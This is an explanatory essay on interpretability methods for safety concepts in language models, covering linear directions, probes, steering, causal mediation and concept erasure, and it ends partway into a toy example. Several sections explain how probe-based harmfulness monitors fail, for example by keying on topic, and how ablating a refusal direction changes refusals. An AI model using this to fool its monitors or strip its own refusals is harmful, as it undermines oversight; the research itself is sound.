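# Whether a single linear direction encodes a safety concept, and how causal tests decide

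## What a direction is, and what it means for a model to use one

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers. Much of the interpretability work on these models starts from the observation that a concept such as refusal, truthfulness or deception often lines up with a single direction in the space of those numbers. Developers already use this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a case study from Google DeepMind, describes small classifiers that use the internal numbers of a Gemini model to flag harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. These classifiers add little computation because the model already computes the numbers to answer the request. Checking every request with a second language model takes far more computation.

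Suppose such a monitor reads one direction, and harmful requests score high on it while harmless requests score low. The model refuses most of the harmful ones. It may refuse them because of their position along that direction, but the monitor's success does not show this. The refusals could instead depend on something else the model computes that correlates with the score.

A correlate is good enough for an alarm as long as the correlation lasts, but sometimes it does not. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) took classifiers that separated broad collections of harmful and harmless requests well and tested them on 70 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. At the threshold that had worked for the broad data, the classifier for a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. This would happen if the classifier's score depended more on a request's topic than on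 its purpose. Changing what the model does, or predicting what it will do on unfamiliar requests, also requires knowing which direction the model uses.

### Activations and directions

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model has a vector of numbers called the activation, with several thousand entries in a mid-sized model. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds that output to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. Information that an early layer adds can remain available to later layers, so researchers usually look for concepts in the residual stream.

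A direction is a vector of length one in the same space as the activations. An activation's value along a direction is the dot product of the two vectors, which is calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

The simplest way to get a direction for a concept is to subtract averages. Take a toy model whose activations have only three numbers. On harmful requests the mean activation is (4, 1, 5), and on harmless requests it is (1, 1, 1). The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the difference-in-means direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). A new request now produces the activation (3, 7, 4). Its value along the direction is

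0.6 × 3 + 0 × 7 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0.

The harmful mean has the value 6.4 and the harmless mean 1.4, so a monitor with its threshold halfway, at 3.9, flags the request. The 7 is the largest number in the activation but has no effect, because the two groups did not differ there on average. The direction includes every average difference between the groups, so if the harmful prompts were also longer, or more often about chemistry, it includes length and chemistry too.

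A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a concept from activations, and its weights form another vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that this vector is a different kind of object from a difference of means, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. A difference of means is a displacement from one point in the space to another, while probe weights are a rule for scoring points. If we record the first number of every activation in units a tenth the size, that number becomes ten times larger. The first number of the difference of means also grows tenfold, but the probe's first weight has to shrink tenfold to keep the probe's scores the same. Treating one vector as the other requires an assumption about how to measure lengths and angles in the space, and few studies state theirs.

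### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the expectation that concepts in general behave this way. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, describe it informally as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some representation space. They also showed that researchers use "represent" in three senses. Some mean that the concept has its own one-dimensional subspace, so that the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". Others mean that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

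Park and colleagues proved how these senses connect at the end of the computation. There the model has one vector, λ, for the text so far and one vector, γ, for each word it might produce next, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the differences for all such pairs point the same way, then a single direction, the one for measuring gender, gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive scale factor.

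The vector added to λ to change gender must raise the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of French against English or affecting any other concept that can vary independently of gender. It therefore needs a positive dot product with the gender direction and a dot product of zero with the directions for those other concepts. In general, this vector differs from the gender direction. The two coincide only under a specially chosen dot product, which Park and colleagues call the causal inner product. Training does not determine that choice, because stretching the word vectors and shrinking the text vectors to match leaves every probability unchanged.

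In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that the proofs for this theory cover only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Agarwal, Navani and Barez, whose results the survey includes, probed and steered six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, and got their best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Why the middle layers should be more linear is still an open problem.

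The hypothesis also needs to be stated more narrowly before anyone can test it. Not all concepts are directions, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the claim didn't cover the counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, the layer, the exact concept and the data. How the concept is defined can change the result. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model of the board game Othello, probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

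### Four claims about a direction

Lee and colleagues draw one further line, between a model's forming a representation and its later computation using that representation. For safety concepts it helps to divide "using" again, which makes four claims in all. With refusal as the example:

- The concept is decodable: a probe can recover from the activations whether the request is one the model will refuse.
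- Changing the direction can produce the behaviour: push the activations far enough along it and the model refuses requests that it would otherwise answer.
- The behaviour depends on the direction: take the direction away and the model answers requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- The direction mediates the behaviour: when the model runs undisturbed, a harmful request changes the value along the direction, and through that change the model comes to refuse.

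Papers slide between these easily, and each can be true where another is false.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how refusal can be decodable from a layer's activations, meaning predictable from them, even if those activations don't cause it. Earlier layers may encode another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) measured the difference between prediction and causation for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that decomposes activations into many learned directions, called features, with only a few active at once. Ablating features that the probe shared with the model's computation flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for equally large sets of features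 that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random sets. The probe had therefore picked up some of what the model uses, along with much that the model mostly ignores.

The best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the best direction for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, searched for the best direction for each task, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best probe was not the best direction to add in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and the better direction to add was closer to the difference of means. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the same split for deception and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where trained classifiers detected better and differences of means steered better. But the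 pattern reversed for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data.

A direction can control a behaviour without mediating it, as a doorbell illustrates. Cutting the mains power silences the bell, and hitting the bell with a spoon makes it ring, but neither mediates between the visitor and the ringing. The mains voltage is the same whether or not anyone is at the door, and spoons play no part in the bell's normal working. The current through the button's wire is the mediator, because it changes when a visitor presses the button and that change makes the bell ring. Similarly, removing a direction from a language model may stop refusals only because many behaviours need that direction, and a large enough change along a direction may trigger a refusal even if the direction plays no part in the model's normal refusals.

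Joshi and colleagues apply the same strictness to published claims about refusal. A correlation shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer. An intervention shows that intervening on that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse).

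### What mediation means

Mediation has an exact definition in causal inference. Here, X is the input, M is the value along the direction at a chosen layer and token position, and Y is the behaviour, for example 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. The hypothesis is that X affects Y through M (X → M → Y), usually alongside a second route from X to Y that bypasses M.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) considers a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. Holding aspirin intake fixed isolates the drug's direct effect. The effect through aspirin can't be isolated the same way, because there is no variable to hold fixed that would block the direct route from drug to disease. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. Any change must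 then be due to the aspirin.

For a language model, let x be a harmless request and x′ a harmful one that resembles it in other respects. M(x) is the value along the direction when the model reads x, and Y(x, m) is the behaviour on x when something sets the value to m. The natural indirect effect is

E[Y(x, M(x′))] − E[Y(x, M(x))],

where E stands for the average over many such pairs. In words: keep the harmless request, give the direction the value it would have had on the harmful request, change nothing else by hand, and see how much more often the model refuses. Suppose it refuses 2% of the harmless requests as they stand, 70% of them with the borrowed value, and 98% of the harmful requests. The indirect effect is then 68 percentage points out of a total effect of 96.

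Running the model normally can't produce the first term, because the value along the direction is always M(x) when the model reads x. The harmless request never occurs with the harmful request's value unless someone intervenes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines the basic kind of intervention as replacing whatever normally computes a variable with a constant. In medicine, it is a serious obstacle that nobody can observe the same patient both on and off the drug, but researchers can run a language model on the same text again with the value changed.

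Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models with this advantage in mind. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set one component of the model, such as a neuron, to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". (They report effects as ratios minus one, whereas Pearl uses differences.) They also intervened on attention heads, which move information between token positions, using sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. Neurons and heads are two candidates for the mediator M,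 and a direction is another. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) organizes the history of interpretability research by the kind of unit used as the mediator.

Under this definition, the indirect effect can be zero even when refusal depends on the direction. One of Pearl's examples shows why. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, then giving it without the drug changes nothing, and the indirect effect is zero, even though the patient would not recover without the aspirin. A direction that triggers refusal only in combination with a second signal would score zero in the same way. The remedy is to also run the comparison in reverse, keeping the harmful request but giving the direction its harmless value, to see whether the model stops refusing. But if the model has two routes to refusal and either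 is enough, it will keep refusing in the reversed test, and only the original comparison will show that the direction has an effect.

### Three interventions

Experimenters intervene on a direction in three main ways. Removal, or directional ablation, sets the component of the activations along the direction to zero, which tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. Addition, or steering, adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, which tests whether the direction can produce the behaviour. Exchange, or an interchange intervention, runs the model on one prompt but replaces the value along the direction with the value from another prompt. This tests mediation because it follows the definition above step by step. Testing decodability requires only a probe and held-out data, with no intervention.

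Exchange has the advantage that every value it inserts is one the model produced on an actual input. Zero may be a value that no prompt produces, and adding a large multiple of the direction can push the activations well outside their usual range. Such off-distribution activations may cause behaviour that is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

Removal depends only on the line a vector lies on, while addition also depends on the vector's length and sign. Yao and colleagues give the example of the best-known refusal experiments, by Arditi and colleagues, which added the difference of means at its full length but rescaled it to length one for removal. The success of both operations then counted as evidence for a single refusal direction.

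## What linear probes can and cannot show

Researchers have to find a direction before they can remove, add or exchange it, and they usually use a linear probe to do so. Training a probe requires only labelled text and the model's recorded activations, so much of the evidence that a model represents a safety concept at all also comes from probes.

### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects prompts with labels, runs the model on each one and saves the activation at a single layer and token position, often the last token of the prompt. The most common kind of linear probe, logistic regression, turns an activation h into a probability:

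p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Here w holds one weight for each entry of the activation, and b moves the threshold. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model, until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The probe's direction is w rescaled to length one.

A good score on the training prompts is very weak evidence that a probe has found the concept. If the activation has 4,000 entries, the probe has 4,000 weights to adjust, and with fewer prompts than weights it can almost always match the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. The probe therefore needs to be tested on prompts outside the training set. Some studies report accuracy on these prompts, and others report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

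The test prompts also have to differ from the training prompts in substance. TruthfulQA, a standard dataset for truthfulness, pairs each of 817 questions with several true and false answers. Sadeghi and Becker split it by question, so that no question supplied answers for both training and testing. They also found that a probe's performance depends on which tokens it is applied to. When they took truthfulness directions fitted at the last token, applied them to every token of the answer and kept the highest score, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.10 in their three models. A probe's performance at one position therefore may not hold in a monitor that scans a whole conversation.

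### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe's high test score can come from its own ability to learn the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers. Such a probe might detect a part of speech that ELMo has computed, or it might only identify the word and learn from the training labels that "dog" is usually a noun.

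Hewitt and Liang made a control task to help tell whether a probe is reading information from the representation or has memorised the task itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

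| Probe | Activations from | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Network with random weights | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

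The linear probe and the larger neural network do equally well on real tags, but the network does nearly as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Accuracy can also mislead when the probe is linear. In the last row, a probe on a network with random weights, running on ELMo's word vectors, comes within a point of the probes on the trained layers, so by accuracy alone training seems to have added almost nothing. Selectivity does show a difference, because the probe on layer 2 is the worst at memorising nonsense tags. Its accuracy on real tags therefore probably owes more to something ELMo computed from context.

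*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control because fixing one tag per word removes the ambiguity of real language, where "run" can be a noun or a verb, and may leave a rather trivial task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control on a model with random weights, and accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily a probe can read word identity from the activations, as well as on the probe's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises a probe that needs a complicated rule or many examples.

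*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe scores and describes the control as random labels for the inputs. If each prompt gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new prompts, so the control can't detect anything. Hewitt and Liang's version works because the same words recur in the test set with the same labels. A similar control for harmful requests would assign one random label to all prompts on a given topic. A probe that does well on this control can identify topics, so its score on harmfulness may partly reflect topic.

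### Information that is present but unused

Even if the probe passes this check and the activations do contain the concept, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models on a task where the concept could not help. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one set of models, they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense was the same in every example. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense.

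Probe accuracy was 78–83% on models trained only on the past tense and 80–83% on models trained on the same amount of mixed data, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from word vectors that other researchers had already trained on ordinary text. With word vectors trained from scratch, accuracy fell to 61–63% on the past-tense models and 61–64% on the mixed-data models. Probe accuracy therefore could not distinguish models that might have used tense from models whose training gave no reason to use it.

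Ravichander and colleagues also trained models on an artificial task, deciding whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" after the first letter in a random half of the strings, which made it irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in models with smaller activations. These experiments used small neural networks as probes, and models much simpler than a transformer. If anything, the result should be more worrying for large language models, because their activations have thousands of entries and their training rewards predicting almost any property of text. One should come close to expecting, by default, that a concept will be decodable from such a model.

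Similar gaps appear in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. In "The actors that the director admires ___ here", the missing verb should agree with "actors", but "director" is closer and can mislead the model. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) found that probes could recover information about the relative clause at every layer of BERT, but changing that information had the expected effect on the verb only in the middle layers (roughly 5 to 8 of 12). There, the change raised the probability of a wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite change lowered errors by 2 points at most, perhaps because the model already made few errors.

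In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023) found that probes can detect whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural from the activation at any word. But interventions showed that BERT relies on this information only at the subject and at words that agree with it. The probing metrics they tried, including description length, could not identify those words. Identifying them took an intervention like amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe reads and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

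### Reading a correlated cue

A probe learns whatever separates the labels in its training dataset. Ravichander and colleagues argue that a probe shows that the activations encode some property correlated with the concept, but not which property or how many such properties there are. In the classifiers that blocked harmless requests, that property was probably the topic of the request.

A label that looks sound can hide what a probe actually detects. Sadeghi and Becker looked for a direction for "unknown", meaning that the model cannot produce the right answer. They put 4,000 factual questions to each of three models, collected six answers per question, and labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six was correct. Probes recovered this label with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.95. But the models could answer "I don't know" and did so for most questions. These questions made up 82%, 92% and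 68% of the "unknown" group in the three models. The direction therefore mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly, which doesn't establish whether the model has the fact.

A harder test supported this. It compared confident errors, which the model repeated in at least four of five further attempts, with errors that varied between attempts. The probe flagged more of the varying errors, but a simple statistic from the model's output, the spread of its probabilities for the first word of the answer, separated the two kinds better than the probe did, and it didn't require looking inside the model.

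### Why the best classifier points away from the difference of means

A probe may detect a cue other than the concept. It can also put weight on a signal that by itself is unrelated to the concept, because doing so improves its accuracy.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The mean activation is (2, 0) for examples with the concept and (0, 0) for examples without it, so the difference of means is (2, 0). Within each group, both numbers have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. On its own, h₂ is useless for detecting the concept because it has the same mean and variance in both groups.

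A classifier based on the difference of means uses only h₁, with a threshold of 1. Each group's mean lies one standard deviation from that threshold, so if the values are normally distributed, the classifier is right about 84% of the time.

Now consider an example without the concept whose h₁ happens to be high. Its h₂ is probably high as well, because the two move together. So h₂ carries information about how much of h₁ is chance, and subtracting some of it cancels part of the noise. The best amount to subtract comes from multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ:

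Σ⁻¹ (2, 0) = (5.56, −4.44), which is proportional to (1, −0.8).

The score h₁ − 0.8h₂ has the same gap of 2 between the group averages, but its variance is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. Each average is now 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations from the threshold, and accuracy rises to about 95%. The cosine between this direction and the difference of means is 1/√1.64 = 0.78, which is an angle of about 39 degrees. With enough data of this kind, logistic regression converges to the same direction.

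The extra accuracy depends on h₁ and h₂ staying correlated. If the correlation vanishes on a new set of prompts but the averages and variances stay the same, the probe's accuracy falls to about 78%, while the difference of means still gives 84%.

Haufe and colleagues described this problem for brain imaging in 2014, and their distinction between a filter and a pattern is now standard. A filter is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from noisy measurements. A pattern describes how the measurements change when the signal changes. Here the filter is (1, −0.8) and the pattern points along (1, 0). Reading a filter as a map of brain activity would be a mistake. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that a decoder often gives weight to sources with no relevant signal just to cancel correlated noise.

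To get from the filter to the pattern, multiply the weights by the covariance of all the activations, with both groups pooled. In the example, with groups of equal size, pooling raises the variance of h₁ to 2, because the groups have different averages, and changes nothing else. The result is

(2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 0.8) = (1.36, 0),

so the weight on h₂ disappears and the difference of means comes back. Sadeghi and Becker show that this holds in general for the covariance-adjusted probe. The correction handles only noise, though: a topic that differs on average between the groups remains in the pattern.

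### Do probing and steering favour the same directions?

The example suggests that a good filter may be a poor direction to add. Adding (1, −0.8) to an activation pushes h₂ down, although the concept has no effect on h₂. The same split appeared in the real models that Sadeghi and Becker searched. Their search covered a continuous family of directions rather than the usual two:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

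Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within the groups and I is the identity matrix. A larger λ makes the direction ignore the covariance more. In the two-number example, λ = 0 gives (1, −0.8), λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4) and λ = 10 gives (1, −0.07), which is almost the difference of means. In real models, a positive λ is also needed when there are fewer examples than entries in each vector, because the estimated covariance matrix then has no inverse. The paper measures λ in units of τ, the average variance per entry within the groups.

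A fair comparison also has to control for the size of each intervention, since almost any large one changes the model's output. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each intervention changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and compared all directions at the same small level of change. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how much more likely the model was to give the true answer than the best false one. For sentiment, they cut off a restaurant or shop review, added "Overall, the experience was" and measured the shift from negative to positive words.

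In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best at much larger values of λ, between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, steering with the direction at λ = τ, which is close to the best probe, moved the model's preference only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference of means.

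When probing and steering used the same sentiment texts, the direction at λ = τ had 22–54% of the effect of the difference of means. Sentiment had looked like an exception because the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means in an earlier test. In that test, the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while steering acted on a prompt with only the first 24. Matching the texts also removed an intermediate direction's advantage over the difference of means in two models and shrank it in the third. With the original texts, that direction had steered sentiment 27–56% better.

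Most of the pattern can be explained by assuming that a push changes the behaviour only through its component along the difference of means. The directions at λ = τ had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. For the same disturbance to unrelated text, they could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the difference of means, which is too little to make up for the low cosines, so the assumption predicts weak steering. Across the whole family, the predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 or higher. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, however, intermediate directions did better than predicted, so other components also matter there.

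The comparison across layers gives another case where a probe can read information that an intervention barely exploits. At layer 28 of Llama's 32 layers, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.94. Adding the difference of means at that layer changed the log-likelihood margin of the true answer by only 0.01, compared with 0.46 at layer 10. The layer's late position can't fully explain this small effect, because sentiment steering in the same model was strongest at layer 28.

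These results are limited because Sadeghi and Becker calculated their probes from a formula instead of training them and used only TruthfulQA to study truthfulness. The two kinds of direction were also harder to tell apart for "unknown", and in Qwen and Gemma the probe produced about as many abstentions as the difference of means. Even so, researchers should check how well a probe's direction steers before reusing it for that purpose.

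### Causal effect with little to decode

Conversely, a probe can do badly on activations that strongly affect the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They trained it to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on a grid until it made no errors. The network computes its answer from one extra token, the CLS token, which gathers information from the patches.

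Huang and Chang ran the network on an image with a square and a rectangle, and on a copy with the rectangle removed. They then replaced the activation at the square in the one-shape image with the activation at the same square in the two-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though the square looks identical in both images. The reverse replacement changed it from 2 to 1. The activation at the square must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image, yet linear probes in those layers recovered the count poorly from shape patches. In the final layers, the same kind of probe exceeded 90% accuracy, but replacing the activation no longer changed the answer. Probes could decode the count from the CLS token with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing that token's activation changed the answer only in the final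 layers.

The late result occurs because once the CLS token has collected the information used for the output, changes at the other patches can't affect the answer. Likewise, a concept in a language model may be easy to read at a position that later computation doesn't use. The middle-layer result is more interesting but harder to interpret, because the probes had to name the exact count out of ten, whereas the replacement only had to change the answer by one. With larger counts, the replacement often moved the answer only part of the way. In a three-shape example, replacing the rectangle's activation raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. So the middle layers probably hold a rough trace of the count rather than the count itself. Huang and Chang also replaced whole activations, so the experiment doesn't identify a direction. They saw the same behaviour across 20 pairs of images, but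 in only one network.

A linear probe can fail completely to detect information that a network uses. Suppose a concept is present when two numbers have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and absent when the signs differ, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the same mean, (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. A later nonlinear layer can still easily compute whether the concept is present. Given enough data, a low probe score therefore rules out a linear readout at that layer and position, but it does not show whether the model has the information or acts on it.

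### Controls, and the claim they support

The most valuable control for a harmfulness probe is a dataset of paired harmful and harmless requests, matched as closely as possible in topic, length and wording, with whole topics held out for testing. Testing on a dataset that other people built for another purpose also helps, since truthfulness probes often do poorly on datasets other than the one they were trained on. Choosing the best of many layers on the test data inflates the score, so that choice needs a separate set of prompts.

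Baselines show what the activations contribute. A classifier given only the words of the request measures how well the text alone predicts the label. A probe on a network with random weights measures how much accuracy remains when the network is untrained, and the random-topic labels show how much the probe can memorise. If the model's own output predicts the label equally well, the probe adds nothing to that prediction. Any later interpretation of the direction should specify whether it refers to the filter or the pattern.

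A probe that passes all of these checks supports roughly this claim: for requests like those tested, a linear readout at this layer and token position detects harmfulness, or something that accompanied it in every dataset, better than a readout from the words alone or from an untrained network.

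## Removing a direction to test whether behaviour depends on it

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads by removing that information and running the model again. If the model decides which requests to refuse based on the value of its activations along some direction, setting that value to be the same for every activation should change which requests it refuses.

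Directional ablation does this by subtracting the part of an activation h that lies along a unit vector r:

h′ = h − r(r · h).

In the earlier toy model, the direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a request with the activation (3, 7, 4) had the value 5.0. Ablation subtracts 5.0 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3, 0, 4) from the activation. This leaves (0, 7, 0), which has the value zero, and doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to the direction.

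But zero can be an unusual value. In the toy model, harmless requests averaged 1.4 and harmful ones 6.4, so ablation puts both groups below the harmless average, and that alone might change the behaviour. Some erasure methods avoid this by keeping the overall average, which would be 3.9 here if the groups were equal in size.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal to find out which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words.

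Ablating one direction often fails to erase a property, because a new probe can find that property in the remaining directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020). INLP trains a linear probe, projects out the directions it uses, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe does better than guessing the most common label. On word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85%, so INLP removes only what a linear probe can detect.

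For each property, Elazar and colleagues ran INLP on BERT's final layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The input included the word in these runs, so BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since almost any large enough deletion will damage a model.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
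|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was close to zero (p = 0.87), but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The more directions were removed for a property, the greater the damage, without exception, so Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance.

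A probe on BERT's final layer detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information did not make word prediction any worse. So the final layer contains information about phrase boundaries that the output doesn't depend on. Earlier layers may still use it, since erasing phrase boundaries in the middle layers did reduce BERT's accuracy when it had to predict hidden words.

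Later layers can also rebuild information that an experimenter erases from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Many single-direction experiments therefore ablate the direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal.

### Erasing a concept with less damage

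BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing of them. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and found that removing random directions did more damage than INLP in two of them. Under Elazar and colleagues' control, those two runs give no evidence that BERT uses the property.

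Mean projection needs far fewer directions than INLP. For each label, it removes the difference between that label's mean activation and the mean of all the others. Removing fine-grained part of speech this way took 45 directions and lowered word-prediction accuracy to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%. The control now supports the conclusion that BERT uses part of speech, but the effect is much smaller than INLP's drop to 15% had suggested. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one such projection removes gender information from word vectors about as well as many rounds of INLP, and disturbs other relations between words less.

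*LEACE* (2023), which introduced least-squares concept erasure, provides the theory behind removing a direction. A linear classifier's average score on a group equals its score on the group's mean activation, so if two groups have the same mean, every linear classifier gives them the same average score. The paper proves that, under the usual training losses, a linear classifier can do no better than ignore the activation if and only if the groups have equal means.

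Ablating the exact difference of means between two groups makes their means equal, so linear probes no longer work on those data. Ablating a trained probe's direction generally leaves some difference between the means. In the earlier two-number example, the means were (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the best probe used the direction (1, −0.8) and was 95% accurate. Projecting out that direction leaves a difference of about (0.78, 0.98) between the means, and a new probe trained on the remaining data is about 68% accurate.

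Least-squares erasure makes the means equal with the smallest average change to the activations. For two groups, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − Δμ × [w · (h − μ)] / (w · Δμ), with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

Here μ is the overall mean, Δμ the difference of means and Σ the covariance of all the activations. In the previous section's terms, the method measures with the filter and subtracts along the pattern. In the two-number example, with groups of equal size, it turns (3, 1) into (1.8, 1), whereas ablating the difference of means gives (0, 1). The least-squares version replaces the first number with the best linear prediction of it from the second, so it keeps the part of the first number that is unrelated to the concept.

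The choice of removal method can change the conclusion. For coarse part of speech in BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while least-squares erasure removed 17 and did the most damage at layer 11. The smaller intervention is more credible evidence of where BERT uses the property, because unrelated damage is less likely to explain the result.

### A model with two coordinates

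Even a small, precise ablation can give misleading results if the prompts are badly chosen. Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers, (c, z), where c is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and z is 1 for requests about chemistry and −1 for all others. The model refuses when c is positive and complies when c is negative, regardless of z.

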